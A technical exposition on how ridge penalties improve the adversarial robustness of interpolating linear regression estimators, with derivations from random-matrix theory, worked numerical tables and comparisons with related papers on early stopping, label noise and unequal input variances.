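Shortening the vector by a tenth raises the standard risk by 0.005 and lowers the robust risk by 0.024. The robust risk is lowest when the vector is scaled by about 0.75. Shrinking it further raises the robust risk because the standard risk grows quadratically with the amount of shrinkage, though even at half its length the vector is slightly more robust than the interpolator. In the two-dimensional version of the problem, the best choice replaces (½, ½) with (⅜, ⅜), which predicts ¾ for a training label of 1.

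Most of the gain comes from the cross term, √(8/π)·ε·√(PR). The worst-case risk lacks this term under a single shift in the mean of all the inputs, and the best shrinkage factor, 0.93, then lowers the risk only from 0.540 to 0.537. The argument for shrinking slightly still holds, since P falls in proportion to t, but the term this reduces is much smaller.

### Length, not direction

A shorter vector might also be a better-directed one. In regression it is not, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why. Take any v in the span with alignment a. The part of θ* outside the span contributes nothing to ⟨v, θ*⟩, so

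a = ⟨v, θ̂₀⟩ ≤ ‖v‖·‖θ̂₀‖ = ‖v‖/√γ.

If a is positive, the squared length of v is therefore at least γa². The component of v along θ* has squared length a², so the orthogonal component has squared length at least (γ − 1)a². Equality holds only if v is a multiple of the interpolator.

The interpolator's direction is thus the best in the span. For a given alignment, any other direction has a larger orthogonal component and hence higher standard and robust risks. So at every ε, the vector in the span with the lowest robust risk is a multiple of the interpolator. A ridge estimate also lies in the span, but it shrinks some directions more than others and so usually points a little further from θ*. Its robust risk can at best equal that of the best multiple. Ridge regression improves robustness in this model because it shortens the estimate, even though it usually makes the direction slightly worse.

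Leaving the span does not help on average either. The training data contain no information about the part of θ* outside the span, so a guess is as likely to point away from it as towards it. Because the robust risk is a convex function of the estimate, the average risk of two opposite guesses is at least the risk of making no guess.

Rescaling a linear classifier's weights by a positive constant does not change its predictions. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, accordingly judge interpolating classifiers by the ratio of contamination to surviving signal, which rescaling also leaves unchanged. A penalty that helps in classification must therefore change the direction of the weight vector.

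Shrinking also has a limited benefit when γ is large. At γ = 8 and ε = 0.4, the interpolator has a robust risk of 1.09, which is worse than the risk of 1 from predicting zero for every input. The best multiple of the interpolator has about a sixth of its length and a robust risk of 0.997. Nearly all the improvement comes from relying less on an estimate that an attacker can exploit, and very little comes from predicting well.

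For larger γ even that small advantage over zero disappears. When s is small, the robust risk is about

1 − (s/γ)·(2 − √(8/π)·ε·√(γ − 1)).

If γ exceeds 1 + π/(2ε²), the bracket is negative. Because the risk is convex in s, every positive s then raises the risk above 1, so the best multiple is zero. At ε = 0.4 the threshold is about 10.8. Above it, an exact fit is still harmful, but no vector in the span gives more robust predictions than the zero vector, which ignores the data.

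### Parallel and orthogonal errors

Donhauser and colleagues explain their result by splitting the error of the ridge estimate into two parts. The parallel error is (1 − a)², the squared distance between θ* and the part of the estimate that points along it. The orthogonal error is P. Since R is the sum of the two, the robust risk becomes

(1 − a)² + (1 + ε²)P + √(8/π)·ε·√(P·((1 − a)² + P)).

They plot both errors, unsquared, against the penalty λ at several values of γ. As λ increases, the orthogonal error falls and the parallel error rises. They argue that some positive penalty minimizes the robust risk because the orthogonal error falls faster than the parallel error rises and, for large enough perturbations, carries more weight in that risk. The standard risk weights the two errors equally and is lowest at λ = 0.

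By Pythagoras, the standard risk is the sum of the squared parallel and orthogonal errors. It is flat near the interpolator, so shrinking the interpolator slightly lowers the squared orthogonal error by as much, to first order, as it raises the squared parallel error. In the example at γ = 2, shortening the interpolator by a tenth lowers the squared orthogonal error by 0.0475 and raises the squared parallel error by 0.0525, so the standard risk rises by only 0.005. Because the two changes nearly cancel, any extra weight on the orthogonal error is enough to favour a small amount of shrinkage, even when the perturbations are small.

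Shrinking the interpolator helps whether or not the orthogonal error falls faster than the parallel error rises. Measured as lengths, the orthogonal error initially falls √(γ − 1) times as fast as the parallel error rises, which is 2.6 times as fast at γ = 8, equally fast at γ = 2, and slower when γ is below 2. At γ = 1.5 and ε = 0.4, where the orthogonal error falls more slowly, multiplying the interpolator by 0.85 still lowers the robust risk from 0.543 to 0.525.

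The balance between the squared errors holds for any small move within the span, so it applies to ridge regression even though ridge regression does not preserve the interpolator's direction. The ridge penalty multiplies each component of the interpolator by a factor below 1, which lowers the alignment and raises the parallel error. To first order, the squared orthogonal error falls by as much as the squared parallel error rises, and the standard risk barely changes. A sufficiently small positive λ therefore gives a lower robust risk than the exact fit at every ε above 0.

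## The exact effect of a ridge penalty

The Pythagoras argument shows that a small enough penalty beats the exact fit, but it doesn't show which penalty is best or how much that penalty improves on the exact fit. Both depend on how strongly the training data represent each direction, because ridge regression shrinks weakly represented directions more. Donhauser and colleagues use the Marchenko–Pastur law to describe these strengths and calculate the limiting robust risk at every λ.

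### Eigenvalues and the Stieltjes transform

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs. The sample covariance matrix Σ̂ = XᵀX/n has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue μ of each one is the mean squared component of the training inputs along it. If the labels are exact, the ridge estimate's component along each eigenvector is μ/(μ + λ) times that of θ*. This component is zero when μ = 0, which means that every training input has zero component along that eigenvector.

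When d exceeds n, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are zero. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the others fill the interval from (√γ − 1)² to (√γ + 1)² in the limit. At γ = 2, half of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between about 0.17 and 5.83.

The theorem uses this law through its Stieltjes transform m(z), which is the average of 1/(μ − z) over the distribution of eigenvalues. Only negative values of z matter here. At z = −λ the transform is the average of 1/(μ + λ) over all d eigenvalues, zeros included, and its derivative m′(−λ) is the average of 1/(μ + λ)². For the Marchenko–Pastur law there is an explicit formula:

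m(−λ) = [γ − 1 − λ + √((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ)] / (2γλ).

So two averages over the eigenvalues, which would otherwise require the eigenvalues of a huge random matrix, follow from γ and λ alone.

### The theorem

Donhauser and colleagues assume standard normal inputs, a true vector of length 1 and consistent Euclidean perturbations of size at most ε. Let d and n grow with d/n tending to γ. For any λ > 0, the robust risk of the ridge estimate then converges to

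R + ε²P + √(8/π)·ε·√(PR),

where

R = λ²m′(−λ) + σ²γ·(m(−λ) − λm′(−λ)),

P = R − λ²m(−λ)².

Here R and P are the limiting values of the standard risk and the squared length of the orthogonal component. The convergence is almost sure, meaning with probability 1 over the draw of the training data, so the formula describes a single large training set and not just an average over many. As λ tends to 0, the formula tends to the robust risk of the minimum-norm interpolator.

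The two-dimensional example shows where these expressions come from. Its one training input, (1, 1), gives Σ̂ the eigenvalues 2 and 0. At λ = 1 the average of 1/(μ + 1) is (⅓ + 1)/2 = ⅔, and the average of 1/(μ + 1)² is (1/9 + 1)/2 = 5/9. If we use these in place of m and m′ and set σ² = 0, the formulas give R = 5/9 and P = 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9. These match the ridge estimate in that example, (⅓, ⅓), whose squared distance from θ* = (1, 0) is 5/9 and whose squared component orthogonal to θ* is 1/9. The match is exact because θ* has equal components along the two eigenvectors, and in high dimensions the randomness of the inputs produces the same balance.

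### How the proof works

The proof starts from the closed form of the ridge estimate. At the minimum of the penalized loss the gradient is zero, which gives (Σ̂ + λI)θ̂_λ = Xᵀy/n, where I is the identity matrix and y is the vector of labels. The labels are y = Xθ* + ξ, where ξ contains the label errors, so

θ̂_λ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ̂θ* + (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Xᵀξ/n.

The first term is the true vector after shrinkage, and the second is what the estimate picks up from label noise. Since (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ̂ equals I − λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, the estimation error is

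θ* − θ̂_λ = λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹θ* − (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Xᵀξ/n.

The robust risk depends on the estimate only through R and P. Both can be computed from the squared length of the estimate's error and the error's component along θ*.

The squared length has a bias part, a noise part and a cross term. The bias part is an average of λ²/(μ + λ)², with each eigenvector weighted by the squared component of θ* along it. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so this weighted average converges to the plain average, λ²m′(−λ). The noise part is close to σ²γ times the average of μ/(μ + λ)². That fraction equals 1/(μ + λ) − λ/(μ + λ)², so the noise part is close to σ²γ(m(−λ) − λm′(−λ)).

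Hastie and colleagues had already proved both limits for a risk averaged over the label noise. Donhauser and colleagues do not average over it, so they also have to show that a single draw of the noise gives the same limits. They show that the cross term vanishes and the noise part converges to its expected value, using concentration inequalities, which bound how far a sum of many independent random terms is from its mean.

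The noise again drops out of the error's component along θ*, leaving λ⟨θ*, (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹θ*⟩. This is a weighted average of λ/(μ + λ) with the same weights as before, so it converges to λm(−λ). Donhauser and colleagues take this limit from Hastie and colleagues' proof for the minimum-norm interpolator, where it appears as an intermediate step. Subtracting the square of the component along θ* from R leaves P. Substituting R and P into the formula for the robust risk completes the proof for λ > 0.

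The theorem holds for fixed λ as d and n grow. The interpolator is the limit as λ falls to 0 at fixed d and n, so extending the theorem to it requires justifying a swap of the two limits. Hastie and colleagues do this for the standard risk by showing that the risk's derivative in λ stays bounded. This works when γ differs from 1, because the nonzero eigenvalues then stay away from zero.

A reader who follows the published proof should watch one detail at this point. For γ > 1, the appendix by Donhauser and colleagues gives the limit of m(−λ) at λ = 0 as 1/(γ(γ − 1)). But m(−λ) has no finite limit there, because each zero eigenvalue contributes 1/λ to the average. The expansion in Hastie and colleagues' paper is

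m(−λ) = (1 − 1/γ)/λ + 1/(γ(γ − 1)) + terms that vanish with λ.

The correct expansion gives λm(−λ) → 1 − 1/γ as λ → 0, so P = (γ − 1)/γ², which agrees with the projection argument. If m(−λ) had a finite limit instead, λ²m(−λ)² would vanish and P would equal R, as if the interpolator had an alignment of 1 and its whole error were perpendicular to θ*. The mistaken limit does not affect the theorem.

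The Gaussian assumption matters more for the robust risk than for the standard risk. Hastie and colleagues' limits for the standard risk hold for any inputs whose coordinates are independent and identically distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four. The robust risk also involves the mean absolute prediction error, and the factor √(8/π) is correct only if that error has a normal distribution. Because rotation does not change the distribution of the Gaussian inputs, the result is the same whether θ* has one nonzero coordinate or thousands. Donhauser and colleagues say the theorem extends to inputs with other covariance matrices, but they do not give the formula.

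### The noiseless case in one variable

With σ² = 0, the alignment a determines everything else. The component of the error along θ* tends to λm(−λ), so

a = 1 − λm(−λ).

This is the average of the fractions μ/(μ + λ) over all d eigenvectors. It equals 1/γ at λ = 0, where the estimate keeps everything in the span of the training inputs, and falls towards 0 as λ grows.

To express λ in terms of a, we can use the quadratic equation that m(−λ) satisfies,

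γλm² + (1 − γ + λ)m = 1.

Multiplying by λ and replacing λm with 1 − a turns it into

γ(1 − a)² + (1 − γ + λ)(1 − a) = λ,

and solving for λ gives

λ = (1 − a)(1 − γa)/a.

Each alignment a between 0 and 1/γ corresponds to exactly one penalty λ, so we can describe a ridge estimate by a instead of λ.

The standard risk without noise is λ²m′(−λ). The derivative of λm(−λ) with respect to λ is m(−λ) − λm′(−λ), and since λm(−λ) = 1 − a, that derivative is also −da/dλ. Therefore

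R = λm(−λ) − λ·(m(−λ) − λm′(−λ)) = 1 − a + λ·da/dλ.

Differentiating the expression for λ gives da/dλ = −a²/(1 − γa²). Inserting this and the expression for λ, we get

R = (1 − a)·[1 − a(1 − γa)/(1 − γa²)] = (1 − a)²/(1 − γa²).

The squared orthogonal component is R − (1 − a)², which simplifies to

P = γa²R.

The limiting robust risk is then

R·(1 + √(8/π)·ε·√γ·a + ε²γa²).

We can check this against the theorem at γ = 2 and λ = 1. The explicit formula gives m(−1) = √8/4 ≈ 0.707, so a ≈ 0.293. The expression for λ then gives (0.707 × 0.414)/0.293 ≈ 1, as it should. The closed form gives R = 0.5/0.828 ≈ 0.604 and P ≈ 2 × 0.0858 × 0.604 ≈ 0.104. The theorem's formulas require m′(−1), and differentiating the quadratic equation gives m′(−1) ≈ 0.604. The theorem then gives the same values, R ≈ 0.604 and P ≈ 0.604 − 0.5 = 0.104.

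Written this way, the robust risk is the error before an attack times a multiplier for the attack's damage. The multiplier depends on √γ·a, the length of the orthogonal component relative to that of the whole error. A penalty raises the error before an attack and lowers the multiplier. At γ = 2 and ε = 0.4, going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 raises R from 0.500 to 0.604 and lowers the multiplier from 1.53 to 1.29. The product rises from 0.766 to 0.780, so λ = 1 is already too strong a penalty there.

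The formula for P also shows how much ridge regression loses by shrinking directions unequally. A rescaled interpolator with alignment a has a squared orthogonal component of (γ − 1)a², the smallest possible in the span for that alignment. For the ridge estimate with the same alignment, this component is γa²R, which is larger by a factor of R/(1 − 1/γ). At γ = 2 and λ = 1, it is 21% larger. The factor is 1 at λ = 0 and rises to γ/(γ − 1) for very large penalties, so the loss is never severe when γ is large.

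### Why the best penalty is positive

The theorem gives the robust risk as a function of λ but does not state where the minimum lies. *Surprising benefits of ridge regularization for noiseless regression*, a 2021 workshop paper by Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues, reports that the minimum lies at a positive λ, and the later paper shows this by plotting the limiting risk. We can prove it from the closed form for all γ > 1 and ε > 0.

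By the chain rule, the slope of the standard risk is

dR/dλ = 2λa³/(1 − γa²)³,

which is zero at λ = 0. The slope of P = R − (1 − a)² at the same point is therefore 2(1 − a)·da/dλ. There a = 1/γ and da/dλ = −1/(γ(γ − 1)), so the slope of P is

2·(1 − 1/γ)·(−1/(γ(γ − 1))) = −2/γ².

Near λ = 0 the standard risk is thus flat while P falls in proportion to λ. The slope of the robust risk comes entirely from P. Since √(R/P) equals √γ at λ = 0, that slope is

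−(2ε/γ²)·(ε + √(2γ/π)).

This is negative whenever ε > 0, so the robust risk initially falls as λ increases from zero, and λ = 0 cannot be the minimum. At γ = 2, a penalty of 0.01 raises R by about 0.0001 and lowers P by about 0.005. At ε = 0.4, this reduces the robust risk from 0.7657 to 0.7628.

Negative penalties help on some correlated data but not here, because they lengthen an estimate whose orthogonal component is already too long. The formulas remain valid for λ down to −(√γ − 1)², where the estimate diverges because λ cancels the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Between that point and 0, the alignment exceeds 1/γ, but dR/dλ is negative, so R rises as λ becomes more negative. P = γa²R and the robust risk at every ε therefore also rise.

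The proof compares ridge estimates only with the minimum-norm interpolator. Peng and Yang point out that results of this kind do not rule out a more robust interpolator.

### Simulations and the size of the penalty

Donhauser and colleagues tested the limits on training sets of n = 1,000 examples at ε = 0.4, both with exact labels and with label noise of variance σ² = 0.2. They varied d to change γ and compared the minimum-norm interpolator with the ridge estimate at its best λ. They fitted the models by running gradient descent from zero for 2,000 steps with a step size of √(1/d). Because training was unstable at large γ, they increased the step size gradually to this value over the first 250 steps.

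The worst consistent perturbation has a closed form and the risks follow directly from the fitted vector, so Donhauser and colleagues did not have to search for attacks. They published their code and report that each run of the experiments takes seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor.

The simulated risks lie close to the theoretical curves for both estimators, with and without noise. This agreement supports using the limiting formula at n = 1,000, but it cannot test the theorem's assumptions because the simulated data come from the same Gaussian model. With exact labels, the best penalty for standard risk is zero, so the best ridge estimate has the same standard risk as the interpolator. Their robust risks differ, and the gap persists even when γ is well above 1.

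In plots of the noiseless robust risk against λ, the minimum lies well above zero and moves to larger λ as γ grows. The closed form explains why the increase is so steep. When the penalty is strong, a is small, and to first order in a the robust risk is

1 − a·(2 − √(8/π)·ε·√γ).

If the bracket is positive, a small amount of alignment lowers the robust risk and the best penalty is finite. The bracket shrinks as γ grows and reaches zero at γ = π/(2ε²), which is about 9.8 for ε = 0.4. As γ approaches that value, the best alignment falls to 0 and the best λ grows without limit. Above it, every finite penalty gives a robust risk above 1, which is the risk of predicting zero for every input. The threshold for a rescaled interpolator is slightly higher, at 1 + π/(2ε²) or about 10.8, because its direction is slightly better than that of ridge regression.

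At moderate γ, by contrast, the best estimate is close to an exact fit. Hastie and colleagues' analysis of cross-validation includes the limit of the mean squared training error, which for exact labels equals (1 − γa)²R. At γ = 2 and λ = 0.2, near the best penalty for ε = 0.4, this is about 0.011. The labels have variance 1, so the estimate leaves about 1% of it unfitted. On fresh inputs, its standard risk is 0.52.

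Choosing λ is harder in practice than in the simulations. Donhauser and colleagues choose it using the true risk, which a learner does not know, and recommend standard tools such as cross-validation as a substitute. Ordinary cross-validation tests each fit on unperturbed held-out examples, so it estimates the standard risk and, with exact labels, would favour the interpolator. A learner would need to estimate the robust risk instead. This is easy in this model. Since a depends only on γ and λ, the best penalty depends only on γ and ε and can be found without validation data. For real data, where the formula may not hold, the learner would have to perturb the held-out inputs, and would need some knowledge of which changes leave the target unchanged to keep those perturbations consistent.

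### What label noise adds

Label noise leaves the limiting alignment unchanged and adds the same amount to both R and P. That amount is the variance term from the theorem, which in terms of a is

V = σ²γa²/(1 − γa²).

The noise contributes fully to P because it shifts the estimate in a random direction, which in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to θ*. An attacker can therefore exploit nearly all of this shift.

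Noise also gives the standard risk a reason to prefer a penalty. Its slope becomes

dR/dλ = 2a³(λ − σ²γ)/(1 − γa²)³,

which is negative until λ reaches σ²γ, the best penalty that Hastie and colleagues derived. For the standard risk this is the only benefit of a penalty, and it disappears when σ² = 0. The robust risk has a second benefit, the reduction of the orthogonal component that exact labels produce, and this remains.

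The formulas show how much of the total gain each source provides. At ε = 0.4, the robust risks are as follows.

| γ | Interpolator, σ² = 0 | Best ridge, σ² = 0 | Interpolator, σ² = 0.2 | Best ridge, σ² = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.766 | 0.746 | 1.130 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 1.019 | 0.955 | 1.148 | 0.977 |
| 8 | 1.090 | 0.999 | 1.151 | 1.000 |

At γ = 2, the best penalty lowers the robust risk by 0.269 with noisy labels but by only 0.020 with exact ones, so almost all of the benefit comes from the familiar reduction in variance. At γ = 8, it lowers the risk by 0.151 with noisy labels and by 0.091 with exact ones, about 60% as much. This percentage keeps rising with γ and tends to 1/√(1 + σ²), which is 91% at this noise level.

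At γ = 8 and σ² = 0.2, the best penalty for standard risk lowers it by only 0.006, because V is 0.029 even at λ = 0. A penalty still changes the robust risk substantially, because the attack term √(8/π)·ε·√(PR) depends on the length of the orthogonal component, not its square. As γ grows, the squared length falls roughly as 1/γ, but the length falls only as 1/√γ. At γ = 8 with exact labels, the attack term still adds 0.197 to the interpolator's robust risk.

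## What the robustness costs in standard error

When the labels are exact, the interpolator has the lowest standard risk of any ridge estimate, so a penalty that improves robustness increases standard risk. The ridge formula gives the standard and robust risks of each estimate, so the increase can be compared with the gain in robustness. The values below are for ε = 0.4.

| γ | λ | Standard risk | Robust risk |
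|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.502 | 0.755 |
| 2 | about 0.20 (best) | 0.518 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.756 | 0.986 |
| 4 | about 3.5 (best) | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.875 | 1.090 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.891 | 1.029 |
| 8 | about 60 (best) | 0.972 | 0.999 |

The first part of the reduction in robust risk barely raises the standard risk. At γ = 2, a penalty of 0.05 achieves more than half of the possible reduction, and it raises the standard risk by about a tenth as much as the penalty that minimizes robust risk. At γ = 4, a penalty of 0.5 does about as well. Achieving the full reduction raises the standard risk much more. At γ = 8, the penalty that minimizes robust risk lowers it by 0.091 and raises the standard risk by 0.097.

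For a small penalty λ, the standard risk rises by about λ²/(γ − 1)³, while the robust risk falls in proportion to λ. So even if attacks are rare, a small enough penalty lowers the average error over attacked and unattacked inputs. Near the penalty that minimizes the robust risk, the robust risk is almost flat but the standard risk is still rising. At γ = 2, going from λ = 0.15 to 0.20 adds about 0.006 to the standard risk and lowers the robust risk by less than 0.001. If ordinary accuracy also matters, a penalty below the robust minimizer is therefore better.

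### Comparison with predicting zero

The zero vector has a standard risk and a robust risk of 1. At ε = 0.4, the interpolator has a higher robust risk than the zero vector once γ exceeds about 3.6. This includes γ = 4, where its standard risk is only 0.75. Its robust risk peaks at about 1.10 near γ = 13, then falls back towards 1 because the interpolator's norm shrinks as γ grows.

A penalty of about 0.25 is enough to bring the robust risk back to 1 at γ = 4. The best penalty brings it to 0.955, so under attack the estimate accounts for 4.5% of the target's variance. This share is 25% at γ = 2 and about 0.1% at γ = 8. Past γ = π/(2ε²), about 9.8 here, the best penalty is infinite, so the best ridge estimate is the zero vector.

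In terms of sample size, that threshold means ridge regression beats the zero vector under attack only if n exceeds 2ε²d/π. With d = 8,000 parameters, that is about 51 samples at ε = 0.1, 815 at ε = 0.4 and 5,100 at ε = 1.

The penalized model is less fragile than the interpolator at these values of γ, but calling it robust would be a stretch. At γ = 4, the best penalty cuts the damage an attack does, measured as robust risk minus standard risk, from 0.269 to 0.138. However, the zero vector has no difference between the two risks, so this measure rewards a model for ignoring its inputs. Robust risk is a better measure, and the best penalty lowers it by only 6%. Doubling the number of samples, which takes γ from 4 to 2, lowers the interpolator's robust risk from 1.019 to 0.766, about four times the reduction that the best penalty achieves.

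### Why accurate prediction still needs a nearly exact fit

*Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) seems to suggest the opposite. It examines how much an estimator's standard risk must increase if it leaves some training error. The analysis uses the same kind of linear model, with noisy labels and a random θ* that has no preferred direction. It derives the estimator with the lowest standard risk among all those that are linear in the labels and have an expected training error of at least T.

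Leaving a little training error costs nothing, up to a threshold of roughly

σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − 1/γ).

Above this threshold, no estimator in the class reaches the lowest possible standard risk. At γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0002, or 2% of the noise variance. The best estimate therefore fits the noisy labels far more closely than θ*, whose training error is σ². Once T exceeds a constant multiple of σ⁴, the excess standard risk is at least proportional to T. If θ* and the noise are Gaussian, these results extend to every estimator with finite variance, linear or not.

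Cheng and colleagues also show that the minimum-norm interpolator comes close to the best standard risk when noise is low. Its risk exceeds the best by about σ⁴/(γ(1 − 1/γ)³), which is 0.0004 in the same example.

With no noise the threshold is zero, and the Pythagoras argument gives the cost directly. Suppose an estimate lies in the span of the training inputs and differs from the interpolator by a vector h. Its excess standard risk is ‖h‖². Its training error is hᵀΣ̂h, which is at most (1 + √γ)²‖h‖², because (1 + √γ)² is the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. Therefore

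excess standard risk ≥ T/(1 + √γ)².

As σ² goes to 0, the exact formula of Cheng and colleagues tends to the same ratio, which is 0.17 at γ = 2. Ridge regression adds considerably more standard risk than this minimum. At γ = 2, the ridge penalty that is best for robust risk leaves a training error of 0.012 and adds 0.018 to the standard risk. The increase is larger because ridge shrinks the weakly represented directions most, and displacement along those directions adds little to the training error but counts in full in the standard risk.

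This agrees with the robustness result once we express both in terms of the training error T. For a small penalty λ, T and the excess standard risk both grow as λ², so the excess risk is proportional to T. The robust risk falls in proportion to λ, and hence to √T. At γ = 2 and ε = 0.4, leaving a training error of 0.0001 raises the standard risk by about 0.0002 and lowers the robust risk by about 0.004. An exact fit is therefore necessary for the lowest standard risk even though it harms the robust risk. Cheng and colleagues measure only the standard risk, but they mention privacy and security as reasons to prefer a model that does not interpolate.

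Their results also cover inputs with unequal variances, but the lower bound weakens as the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest grows. They note that the bound becomes vacuous in settings such as kernel regression, where some variances are close to zero.

### Label noise makes part of the gain free

With noisy labels, raising the penalty λ from 0 to σ²γ lowers both the standard and the robust risk, so there is no trade-off over that range. At γ = 2 and σ² = 0.2, the limit is λ = 0.4. Raising λ to this value lowers the standard risk from 0.700 to 0.622 and the robust risk from 1.130 to 0.903, which is 84% of the largest possible reduction in robust risk. Getting the rest requires raising λ to about 1.3, where the robust risk is 0.861 and the standard risk is 0.661, still below the interpolator's 0.700.

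At some values of γ, the most robust ridge estimate has a higher standard risk than the interpolator. Noise lowers the value of γ above which the most robust penalty is infinite, from π/(2ε²) to π/(2ε²(1 + σ²)), or about 8.2 in this example. At γ = 8, just below this threshold, the most robust ridge estimate is almost the zero vector and has a standard risk close to 1, compared with 0.904 for the interpolator.

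When labels are noisy, stopping slightly short of an exact fit may also not be enough for robustness. In *Near-Interpolators*, Wang, Sonthalia and Hu (2024) studied estimates whose training error is positive but below the noise variance σ². They assumed that the i-th input has variance i^(−α) for some α above 1, so a few inputs vary much more than the rest. For any fixed training error in this range, the squared length of the estimate grows at least as fast as n^α. In their simulations, this growth barely raises the standard test error. But under inconsistent Euclidean perturbations, the robust risk contains the term ε²‖θ̂‖², so it grows without limit at a fixed ε. Avoiding this growth on such data requires a training error of at least σ². With exact labels the problem doesn't arise, because the interpolator is never longer than θ*.

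### Unequal input variances

When the input variances are unequal, the standard risk is flat at λ = 0 only if the strength of the signal is unrelated to the variance. If θ* is concentrated in the high-variance directions, a small positive penalty raises the standard risk, so the best penalty can be negative. Wu and Xu show that, without noise, a small positive penalty lowers the standard risk if θ* is concentrated in the low-variance directions. In one of their examples, a quarter of the directions have variance 5, the others have variance 1, and the signal strength is a power of the variance. The best penalty for standard risk then has the opposite sign to the exponent.

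What survives is the fall in P, the squared length of the orthogonal component. Let cᵢ be the component of θ* along the eigenvector of Σ̂ with nonzero eigenvalue μᵢ, and let q be the sum of the cᵢ², the share of θ* that the training inputs capture. At λ = 0, the squared length of the ridge estimate falls at the rate 2Σcᵢ²/μᵢ. Its squared alignment falls at q times that rate. P is the difference between the two, so its slope is

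−2(1 − q)·Σcᵢ²/μᵢ,

which is negative whenever the data miss part of θ*, for any input variances.

If θ* lies mainly in low-variance directions, a small penalty lowers both R and P, so it improves robustness without raising standard error. If θ* lies mainly in high-variance directions, the same penalty raises R and lowers P, both in proportion to λ, and the size of the attack determines which change matters more.

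In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the interpolator by s gives (s/2, s/2). If the two inputs have variances v₁ and v₂, the standard risk is v₁(1 − s/2)² + v₂s²/4. Reducing s slightly from 1 raises this risk at the rate (v₁ − v₂)/2, which is zero only when the variances are equal. With v₁ = 1.5 and v₂ = 1, shrinking the interpolator lowers the robust risk only if ε exceeds about 0.36. At ε = 0.3, the multiple with the lowest robust risk is longer than the interpolator, and a negative penalty produces it. So the conclusion that some positive penalty helps at every ε above 0 applies to the equal-variance model. With unequal variances, a positive penalty may help only above a minimum attack size.

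A shift in the test inputs does not by itself favour a penalty either. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* proves that if θ* has no preferred direction, the best penalty is σ²γ for any covariance of the training and test inputs, which is zero without noise. Some shifts even favour a negative penalty. In an MNIST experiment, the best penalty fell from 1.03 on the full test set to −0.48 on a test set without the digits 2, 3 and 4. Unlike these shifts, the attacker in the robust risk chooses its perturbation after seeing θ̂.

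### When inconsistent attacks force a trade-off

Under consistent perturbations, θ* has a robust risk of zero, so the increases in standard error in the table come entirely from having too few samples. If the attacker may also change the target, a trade-off can remain even with unlimited data. Scetbon and Dohmatob work out when this happens in the companion paper, for data whose k-th direction has variance k^(−β), with β > 1, and where the squared coefficient of θ* in that direction is k^(−δ).

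When δ > 1, the squared length of θ* stays bounded as d grows, and an accurate model can also be about as robust as any linear model. When δ ≤ 1, that length grows without limit. The late directions then contribute much of the length of θ*, which the attacker exploits, but very little of the target's variance. A robust model has to shrink its coefficients in those directions, which makes it somewhat less accurate. For some attack sizes in this regime, the best robust risk tends to zero while the robust risk of every sufficiently accurate model stays of constant order.

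In simulations with d = 10,000, the ordinary least squares estimate became more accurate as the sample size grew, and its robust risk approached that of θ*. The robust risk of θ* was close to the best achievable for δ above 1 but far from it for smaller δ.

Up to constant factors, the most robust linear model under Euclidean attacks is a ridge-type shrinkage of θ* with penalty ε². When all variances are equal, this multiplies θ* by 1/(1 + ε²). At ε = 0.4 the shrunken vector has a standard risk of about 0.019, and robustness can begin to fall only when the standard risk is pushed below that level. The estimates in the table are far above it, with standard risks of 0.5 or more.

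### Choosing the penalty without knowing θ*

Donhauser and colleagues choose λ using the true risk. For practice they suggest cross-validation, which estimates only the standard risk. Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes for Gaussian noise of known variance, takes less computation than cross-validation but also estimates only the standard risk.

The robust risk under consistent perturbations also depends on P, and splitting θ̂ into parts parallel and perpendicular to θ* requires knowing the direction of θ*. Testing on perturbed held-out inputs has the same problem, because a learner who could list every consistent perturbation would already know that direction. A single training example with an exact label would then give the length of θ*, leaving nothing to estimate.

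In the Gaussian model, the limiting formula avoids this problem, and it does not require knowing the length of θ* either. Without noise, doubling θ* doubles the ridge estimate and multiplies the robust risk by four at every λ, so the λ that minimizes the risk stays the same.

For other data, the inconsistent robust risk is a workable substitute. It can be computed from the standard risk, which cross-validation estimates, and the length of θ̂, which the learner can measure. It is never lower than the consistent robust risk, but it also penalizes the part of the estimate that points along θ*, so minimizing it shrinks the estimate too much. At γ = 2 and ε = 0.4, it is lowest at λ of about 0.55, nearly three times the value that minimizes the consistent robust risk. The consistent robust risk at that λ is 0.758, so the substitute achieves only about 40% of the available improvement. It works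 much better at γ = 4, where most of the estimate is perpendicular to θ* and the chosen penalty gives a robust risk of 0.957, compared with the best possible 0.955.

The learner also has to know ε. With a penalty of 0.20 at γ = 2, the robust risk is 1.20 if the attacker has ε = 1 instead of 0.4, which is worse than the risk of the zero vector. A related difficulty arises beyond linear models. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), which analyses very wide networks as kernel methods, proves that in noisy regression on functions of d variables, no single estimator can guarantee the desired error rate for every attack size if the function's smoothness is at most d/2.

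*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tested kernel ridge regression, which applies the same penalty to a nonlinear model, on four image datasets with a range of penalties and attack strengths. Strong penalties improved accuracy under larger perturbations on three sets of small greyscale images (FMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST), but did not consistently help on the house-number images of SVHN. No single penalty was best for every dataset and attack strength.

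## Early stopping and adversarial training as substitutes for a penalty

People who want a robust model often stop training before the fit is exact, as Rice and colleagues did with deep networks, or train on adversarially perturbed inputs, instead of adding a ridge penalty. In linear regression, both methods can shrink the estimate, so both could substitute for a penalty. How well they do so depends on the directions in which they shrink it, and adversarial training sometimes does not shrink it at all.

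### Gradient descent as a filter

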